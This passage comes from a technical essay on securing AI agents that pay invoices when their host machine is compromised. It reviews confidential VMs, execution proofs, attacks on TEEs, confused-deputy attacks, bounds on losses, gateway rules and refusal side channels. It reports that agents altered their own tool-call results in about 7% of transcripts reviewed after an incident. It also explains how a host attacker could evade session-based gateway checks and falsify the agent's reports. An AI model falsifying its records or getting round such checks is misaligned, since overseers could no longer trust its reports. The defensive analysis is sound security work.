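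The redirection in the first step is weaker. Wu and colleagues consider an agent that tries to open direct connections, but don't discuss an attacker who controls the kernel that runs the eBPF programs. If that kernel belongs to the agent's VM, a host attacker can remove the programs, and the launch measurement won't show it. Airlock's firmware restriction addresses this. Like any shared broker, Grimlock's proxy could also expose every agent it serves. The paper reports no measurements.

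### Evidence from an untrusted host

*VET Your Agent* (Grigor, Birnbach and colleagues, 2025) instead assumes that the operator of the agent's machine is malicious, and lets outsiders check each output without trusting that machine. VET stands for verifiable execution traces. A published identity document lists the agent's model, its tools and how to verify each one.

When an outside provider runs the model, the main method is a Web Proof. The agent's machine and an independent notary jointly carry out the encrypted connection to the provider, and neither can complete it alone. The notary signs a commitment to the exchange without seeing its content. The agent's machine can later show a verifier the model's answer without revealing the API key.

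This stops a host attacker from inventing a model's answer. If the company required such a proof for every payment, the attacker could no longer falsely claim that the model had proposed paying a stranger $9,800. But the proof doesn't show that anyone approved the payment, and a text attacker may have persuaded the model to propose it. The agent's machine also still holds the credentials.

Grigor and colleagues acknowledge further limits. The host can suppress or delay answers, run the agent repeatedly and select which answer to present, or reuse an old proof. A payment service would therefore still need nonces and expiry times. If the notary's signing key leaks, the proofs lose their value.

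The first message in a conversation took roughly 15% to 80% longer with a Web Proof than with a direct request. By the 32nd message, it took about two to eight times as long, because each message resends the growing conversation. A proxy in trusted hardware added only about 1% to 20%, but it can read everything that passes through it. In a demonstration with a trading agent, Grigor and colleagues used the proxy for public market prices and Web Proofs for the model. An authenticated decision by the model took 5.8 seconds with a Web Proof and 4.2 seconds with the proxy, delays that are acceptable for paying invoices.

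### Hostile replies to protected code

Protected memory doesn't stop the code inside from acting on false information from outside. An enclave or a confidential VM often depends on untrusted software for storage and other services. In an Iago attack, that software returns values crafted to make the protected code misbehave. The attack is named after the character in *Othello* who deceives his commander with false reports.

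*Relativising Integrity and Robustness* examines this problem for programs that run partly inside an enclave and partly outside. It compares the divided program with a reference version that keeps every function inside. The division is safe for integrity if an attacker on the outside can't cause any sequence of actions that the reference version could never produce. The paper applies this test to models of three systems:

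- A sample program for SGX gave the host a memory address that identified an encrypted session, and later accepted any address within the enclave. The host could point to data it had supplied itself and so choose the encryption key. The repaired version gives out a session number and looks it up in a table inside the enclave.
- A one-time-password token stored its counter in an untrusted file system. Encryption kept the host from reading or forging the counter, but the host could restore an old copy, and the token then issued the same password twice. The repair keeps a version number in storage that resists such rollback.
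- Secret Network, a blockchain, runs confidential transactions in SGX enclaves. A host could run a transfer as a simulation that never took effect, and learn from the result whether the sender had enough money. The repair reveals the result only with proof that the network has published the transaction.

In every division that the paper proves safe, the protected code uses a value from the host only if it checks that value against state the host can't touch. The proofs cover models of the programs and leave out side channels, timing and availability.

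A platform attacker could reset the Airlock VM's count of daily payments in the same way, because CCA protects memory but not stored data. Abdollahi and colleagues tried a file system that detects such rollbacks by registering each new state of the disk with an outside service. It slowed reads of large blocks from 112 to 14 megabytes per second, which they attribute to the board's lack of encryption hardware.

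Airlock's enforcer also receives data from the agent's kernel, which an attacker may control. That kernel writes a description of the shared memory, including where each queue begins and how long it is, and the Airlock VM uses the description to find the data. If the Airlock VM accepted a false position or length, the attacker might read or change memory outside the shared region. By default, the Airlock VM's Linux kernel handles the socket traffic, so a bug there could give the attacker control of the whole enforcer. Abdollahi and colleagues assume that these components process hostile input correctly. This is a large assumption under Anderson's third condition because the trusted computing base includes a complete Linux kernel, although the interface the agent can attack is much smaller.

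### Side channels and software attacks

Code can reveal secrets through its timing or its use of shared parts of the processor, even if nobody can read its memory. Airlock removes many but not all of these channels between the agent's VM and the outer machine. The agent's VM still has to contact the outer machine to read some device settings, and an agent that cooperates with an attacker there could leak documents it has already read by encoding them in the values or timing of these accesses. The agent can't leak the bank key this way because the key is in the Airlock VM. A gateway on separate hardware shares no processor with the agent, which avoids this kind of leak between them.

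Attackers who control the host have also broken the isolation with software. A chronology on the blog Unmitigated Risk describes CacheWarp (2023) as the first software attack to defeat SEV-SNP's protection against tampering. It also lists a flaw, found by Google in February 2025, that let attackers load malicious microcode, the processor's low-level instructions, on AMD machines. *Proof of Cloud* (2025), a paper on assurance for confidential VMs in data centres, cites further attacks that use malicious interrupts or observe the processor's cache.

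*Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) reports a more fundamental attack, which uses only software to extract the secret seed behind the attestation keys of AMD's EPYC Milan server processors. As the title suggests, an attacker with this seed could make a vulnerable machine pass for an updated one. A company that relied on attestation would then send its bank key to a machine whose memory the attacker could read.

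### Attacks on the memory bus

An attacker with physical access can also target the connection between the processor and its memory chips. In *An Off-Chip Attack on Hardware Enclaves via the Memory Bus* (2019), researchers observed which memory addresses an SGX enclave used. They couldn't read the encrypted contents, but the pattern of addresses alone can reveal secrets. Three attacks published in 2025 went much further, each using a small device placed between the processor and the memory.

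| Attack | Memory | Technologies affected | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap | DDR4 | SGX | The attacker infers protected data from its encrypted form and can obtain attestation keys |
| Battering RAM | DDR4 | SGX, SEV-SNP | The attacker redirects memory accesses and can read and change SGX-protected data |
| TEE.fail | DDR5 | TDX, SEV-SNP | The attacker obtains attestation keys from current server processors |

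The equipment is cheap. KU Leuven, where part of the Battering RAM team works, puts the cost of the team's device at under 50 euros, and Unmitigated Risk puts the cost for TEE.fail at about $1,000. Schneier (2025) writes in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* that TEE.fail also requires control of the operating system kernel. A dishonest cloud operator could easily meet this requirement, since it controls both the kernel and the hardware. SecurityWeek quotes the researchers as saying that TEE.fail also breaks the attestation of Nvidia's graphics processors, which depends on a confidential VM. The Hacker News (2025) reported no evidence that anyone had used TEE.fail in a real attack.

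The manufacturers don't regard these attacks as failures of their products. AMD says in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it plans no mitigations because physical attacks are outside the scope of SEV-SNP. Intel (2025) also still excludes such attacks, but its reply to WireTap and Battering RAM adds that an integrity mode on its newer server processors can provide additional protection against attacks that redirect memory, as Battering RAM does. Intel also advises anyone who relies on attestation to find out who physically controls the machine, which platform owners can demonstrate through the certificates they hold.

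That advice matters because an attacker could extract an attestation key from a server they own and use it to make an unprotected machine elsewhere look genuine. The company can reduce this risk by accepting attestations only from particular machines in data centres it trusts. The company then depends on the operator's physical security, so a confidential VM protects the bank key more reliably from the operator's software and remote intruders than from the operator's staff.

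A remote attacker who has taken over only the agent's VM can't install a device on the memory bus, so these physical attacks don't weaken Airlock against a host attacker. They matter more on laptops and phones, which Airlock is also meant for, because a thief has physical access to the device. Researchers won't know whether CCA resists similar attacks until they can test commercial hardware.

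## What a compromised host can still do

Suppose the company's gateway runs on its own machine, holds the only copy of the bank key and enforces the payment policy without error. It still has to accept requests from the agent host so that the agent can make payments. An attacker who takes over that host can therefore request any payment the policy permits, and can read, hide or falsify whatever passes through the host.

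### The confused deputy

The agent that pays refunds because another agent asked is one example of a confused deputy. The term comes from Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988), which tells what he calls a nearly true story about Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time. Users could run a shared compiler and name a file for its debugging output. The compiler also collected usage statistics, so it had permission to write to any file in its own directory, which also held the billing records. A user named the billing file for the debugging output, and the compiler overwrote it. The operating system allowed this because it checked the compiler's rights, not the user's.

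Hardy's diagnosis was that the compiler "serves two masters and carries some authority from each" but could not specify which authority it was using for which file. Tymshare added a system call for choosing between the two authorities, but some programs soon needed more than two. Hardy preferred capabilities, references that both identify a file and grant the right to use it. The user would have to give the compiler a capability for the output file, and a user with no right to the billing file would have no capability for it. *From Attack Surface to Defense Architecture* (2026) applies this diagnosis to coding agents, whose two masters are the person who installed the agent and whatever outside content it read last.

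*Proof-of-Continuity* (2026) formally defines a confused deputy as a case where a user *U* lacks a privilege that a deputy *D* has, *U* sends *D* a request, and *D* exercises the privilege as a consequence. If the bank key is on the agent host, an attacker there already has the privilege and needs no deputy. Moving the key to the gateway prevents the attacker from stealing it from the host, but the attacker can still misuse the gateway by sending it requests, so the definition now applies. This is an improvement, because the gateway can refuse requests. But the definition also fits every honest payment, since the agent has no bank privilege of its own either, and the gateway can't determine from the request whose purpose a payment serves.

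An approval for one exact payment works much like Hardy's capability. But Hardy's user couldn't supply a capability he didn't have, while an attacker on the host can supply every approval the host has received. Capabilities limit the attacker to the host's own authority but don't reduce that authority.

The agent can also be the confused deputy. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) classifies the Nx attack this way because the malware tried to start coding assistants with documented options that skip permission prompts. The attack is a borderline case under the formal definition, because the malware could already read the same files itself and gained no extra authority.

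### The most the attacker can take

Let *B* be the account balance, *c* the cap per payment, *n* the number of payments allowed per day, and *t* the number of days until the company detects the attack and the bank stops paying. The loss *L* then satisfies

*L* ≤ min(*B*, *c* × *n* × *t*)

If payments are capped at $500 each and 20 a day, and the compromise is detected after two days, the host can send at most $20,000, all of it to known payees. *APEX* (2026), a design for agent payments, states a similar guarantee that no sequence of requests can spend more than the budget in one period if the system checks the budget before each payment settles.

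If the account holds $250,000, an attacker who steals an unrestricted key can send all of it to any account in one payment, so faster detection may not help. If the account holds only $15,000, the most the attacker can take is $15,000 with or without the policy, and the policy only restricts who receives the money.

| Policy | Bound | Legitimate work it blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Stolen key without limits | $250,000, to anyone | None |
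| The company's policy, detection after two days | $20,000, to known payees | Invoices above $500, payments after the 20th in a day, first payments to new suppliers |
| The same with a $250 cap | $10,000, to known payees | Also invoices between $250 and $500, including the one for $420 |
| The same with 10 payments a day | $10,000, to known payees | Also the 11th to 20th payments on a busy day |
| The same with a total of $3,000 a day | $6,000, to known payees | Also anything beyond $3,000 in a day |
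| The same with detection after one day | $10,000, to known payees | Nothing further, but someone has to check payments daily |
| The same without the payee list | $20,000, to anyone | Only invoices above $500 and payments after the 20th |

Halving the cap and halving the number of payments have the same effect on the bound but block different legitimate payments. A company with many small invoices should lower the cap, and one with a few large invoices should lower the count. The payee list doesn't change the bound, but it makes the attack much less profitable unless the attacker controls or colludes with a supplier. The list can also block legitimate payments, as in Kodathala's test, where the gateway blocked a first payment to a new payee.

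The bound also depends on how the gateway counts a day. If the count resets at midnight, a 48-hour attack that begins late on Monday covers parts of three calendar days, so the attacker can make 60 payments, worth $30,000. A limit of 20 payments in any 24-hour period keeps the bound at $20,000.

### Valid approvals for the wrong payments

If the gateway requires an approval for each exact payment, the attacker can't make payments that nobody approved. But an approval can remain valid after the company has changed its mind. *ActWithin* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calculates how much money an attacker who controls the paying agent can misdirect by using such approvals, without forging anything.

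In their example, a company owes four payments of 12, 4, 4 and 4 units. For each payment, it approves the original recipient and one alternative, but it allows at most one change across all four. It then decides to change the recipient of the 12-unit payment. The payments fall due before the service that executes them can verify this decision.

| Limit on payments to alternative recipients | Worst wrong payments | Total |
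|---|---|---|
| 12 units in total | The original 12-unit payment and three alternative payments of 4 | 24 |
| One payment | The original 12-unit payment and one alternative payment of 4 | 16 |

The first limit can't be lower than 12, because the company may need to redirect the largest payment. Counting payments works better, but no rule can reduce the loss below 16 without refusing approved work. The attacker can submit the complete plan in which only the second recipient changes. The company approved that plan too, so a service that would carry it out for an honest agent must also carry it out for the attacker.

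Zheng and colleagues prove this minimum for batches of any size. In batches of 16 to 64 payments with simulated amounts, counting lowered the calculated worst case by 16% to 17% when a quarter of the payments could change, but by 1.3% when only one payment in 64 could change. Verifying the current plan before each payment is due would eliminate the loss, so the company should cancel outdated approvals at the service and delay any payment that can wait.

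### False reports

The attacker can influence the detection time *t* more than any other term, because they control what the agent reports. They can show the company a confirmation for the $420 invoice after sending the money to a different supplier. If the company learns about payments only from the agent, *t* has no limit, and at $10,000 a day the attacker can empty the $250,000 account in 25 days. The two-day figure is realistic only if someone compares the bank's records with the company's orders every two days, on a machine the attacker doesn't control.

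Agents have falsified their own records without an intruder on the host. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues, 2026) cites an investigation of the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents breached Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. The research organization METR found that agents had altered the results of their tool calls in about 7% of the transcripts it reviewed.

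Hua and colleagues propose that software in the agent's framework sign a digest of the record after every entry and send it to the user, so that the user can detect later changes. The agent's provider would also deposit money, which would go to the user if the record proves that the agent broke a promise. Across three benchmarks, the system detected a violation in 63.6% of the runs that contained one, and in 79.8% when the agents recorded approvals and other relevant facts in a structured form.

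The design assumes that nobody tampers with the recording itself. Its signing key comes from the same software that records the tool calls, so an attacker who controls the host could presumably sign false entries. As with Airlock's log, only entries from before the takeover would remain reliable.

### Data that the host may read

An agent that can read confidential records and send messages can leak the records through two permitted calls. Millstone, Akidau and colleagues (2026), in *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary*, try to block this leak with a proxy between the agent and the services it uses. In their threat model, the agent may propose any call, because of an attack, a model error or ordinary work on its task. The attacker may write the task or plant text in the data, but can't change the policy, bypass the proxy or fake the identity that the platform attaches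 to each call. The tests therefore don't cover an attacker who controls the host.

The proxy applies rules at two points:

1. Before a call reaches the service, the proxy allows it, refuses it or holds it for an outside decision. It can also narrow a search, for example to one project, and remove fields the agent may not change.
2. Before the reply reaches the agent, the proxy removes records and fields that the agent may not see and masks sensitive text, such as passwords, in what remains.

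The owner of the data sets the maximum access. Whoever builds the agent can restrict this further but can't extend it.

Millstone and colleagues ran 3,621 trials with four models on simulated versions of Jira and ServiceNow, two systems for managing workplace tasks and requests. In the main comparison, they gave the agents the same six data-handling rules in the prompt, with and without the proxy.

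| Outcome | Prompt rules only | Prompt rules and proxy |
|---|---|---|
| Protected data reached the model | 52.1% | 0.0% |
| A protected value appeared in the final answer | 3.7% | 0.2% |
| A forbidden change took effect | 5.5% | 0.0% |
| Any of these failures | 57.6% | 0.2% |
| The agent did what the user asked | 79.1% | 60.9% |
| The agent did permitted work without a failure or disclosure | 22.0% | 58.9% |

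The first row matters most for a compromised host, because an attacker who controls the host can read data that reaches the model even if the agent never repeats it. Without any rules in the prompt, protected values appeared in 27.5% of final answers. The rules made that much less common, but the data still reached the model almost as often as it did without them.

The drop in completed tasks would probably be smaller in ordinary work, because most of the tasks were designed to make the policy intervene. In 12 of the 71, the policy refused or held the requested operation, which counted as a failure.

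Removing a value doesn't always keep it secret. Four final answers contained a protected email address that the agent had worked out from a visible name and the organization's usual address format. In another trial, the agent searched a hidden email field and learned about its contents from the number of matches.

If the proxy ran on a separate machine, the data it removed would never reach a compromised host, but the attacker would still get the data it let through. The guarantees in *SecureClaw* (2026) have the same exception. They are meant to hold even if the agent's runtime is hostile, but they don't cover information released through authorized summaries or permitted actions.

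A compromised host can also use payments to send data. If the bank allows a 140-character reference, the host can use 20 payments a day to send 2,800 characters to anyone who can read a listed supplier's bank statements. The gateway could prevent this by generating each reference from the order records. Covert channels, such as those that remain in Airlock, are harder to close because they don't depend on the content of a request.

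### Permitted calls that are harmful together

A gateway can also refuse a call because of earlier ones. The gateway in *Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) records the types of action an agent has taken in a session and keeps a list of pairs of types that must not occur together. It refuses any action that would complete a pair. If the list pairs "read confidential data" with "send outside the company", an agent that has done one can't do the other in the same session. A second list covers longer sequences, such as reading a document, copying it elsewhere and then sending the copy.

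Muruaga proves that these rules prevent every prohibited outcome if the gateway evaluates calls one at a time and if, for each outcome, the list contains at least one pair that the outcome requires. On InjecAgent, a benchmark of attacks on agents that use tools, the rules blocked all 544 data-theft attacks. After Muruaga removed one pair from the list, 39.9% of these attacks succeeded.

The threat model lets an attacker take over one agent completely but assumes the gateway stays intact. To simulate this on AgentDojo, Muruaga inserted the harmful call right after the agent's first legitimate one, so the model's own resistance made no difference. The rules cut the success rate of attacks that sent data or money out from 75% to 100%, depending on the domain and type, to zero. But in the InjecAgent category where a single permitted call does the harm, 60.4% of attacks still worked. The $450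 payment to a supplier who is owed nothing is an attack of this kind.

The rules also blocked legitimate work. The completion rate on AgentDojo's banking tasks fell from 68.8% to 50.0%, or to 58.8% when a simulated person could approve some of the refused actions.

An attacker who controls the host can avoid the rules by splitting an attack between sessions, because the gateway starts each session with an empty history. The attacker could read the data in one session, save it on the host's disk and send it in the next. Keeping one history for the whole host would prevent this, but after a few weeks it would probably also block most ordinary combinations of tool calls.

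In the payment example, the company should prohibit changing a supplier's account number and then paying that supplier, which would send the $20,000 to the attacker. Checking for this combination within one session isn't enough, because the attacker can wait a day between the steps. The company should require a person on another machine to approve account changes.

### What refusals reveal

Refusals can also leak information. *Causality Laundering* (Chinaei, 2026) describes an attack in which an agent requests something protected, learns from the refusal, and passes on what it learned through a later call that looks harmless. For example, a refusal to open a salary record may confirm that the record exists. A system that tracks only the data an agent has received misses this leak, because the refused request returned no data.

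Chinaei's defence records each refusal and treats the next tool call as possibly influenced by it. In a test, it blocked an attack that a simpler tracker missed. The evaluation used three hand-written scenarios, only one of them about refusals, and did not involve a model. Chinaei acknowledges that the rule can block harmless calls that follow a refusal, and can miss information that the agent passes on several steps later.

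The defence also assumes that the attacker can't modify the agent's code. An attacker who controls the host sees each refusal directly and can use any remaining connection to pass on what they learn. The gateway therefore has to limit what each refusal reveals. Millstone and colleagues' proxy reports only that a call failed, without naming the policy or the reason. If a gateway answers only yes or no, and its timing reveals nothing more, each request reveals at most one bit, and *k* requests can distinguish at most 2^*k* possibilities.

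An attacker could use such answers to find the company's payment cap, but every successful probe is a real payment that counts against the daily limit. The gateway logs every refused probe, and if the company treats a series of refusals as an alarm, probing shortens *t*.

### Stopping the work

An attacker who controls the host can switch the agent off, and no outside component can prevent this. A less obvious way to block payments is to exploit the limits that protect the company's money. Zheng and colleagues note that an attacker can use up a quota before an honest request arrives. If the bank accepts payments of one cent, 20 of them to a listed supplier cost the company 20 cents and block every invoice for the rest of the day. An attacker can also flood the approver with requests, which may cause the gateway to lock the agent out.

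A minimum payment would make this more expensive for the company without preventing it. If the host could use them, ten extra payments for emergencies wouldn't help and would raise the two-day bound from $20,000 to $30,000. The company needs another way to pay urgent invoices, such as an employee with a separate login on a separate machine.

Muruaga's gateway refuses every action when it can't reach its record store, so that nothing happens without a record. As a result, anyone who can interrupt that connection can stop the payments.

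### Two readings of "meaningfully secure"

None of these designs prevents all misuse by a compromised host, and the result by Zheng and colleagues suggests that better engineering alone won't change this. As long as a service has to complete approved work before it can verify what the company currently wants, an attacker can choose the wrong part of that work. The company could remove the host's authority altogether, but then the agent couldn't do its job.

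The phrase can also mean that the company knows the most it can lose and can later establish what happened. For payments, a gateway on a separate machine or a bank that enforces the limits itself can provide this. This requires that the limits, the running count and the record are outside the host, that no other path leads to the same account, and that the attacker hasn't also taken over the gateway or the bank. Within the time *t* used in the bound, someone also has to compare the record with what the company owed. This condition is the easiest to neglect, since it depends on people's routines and none of the experiments tested it.

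The second reading is more useful for payments than for confidential data. With payments, the company can compare the maximum loss with the cost of tighter limits, and may recover some of the money. With confidential data, a gateway that releases at most 50 customer records a day limits a two-day theft to 100 records, plus any already on the host. But the company can't reverse the disclosure, and even an accurate log only helps it identify which customers to notify. Keeping unneeded records off the host is safer than relying on early detection.
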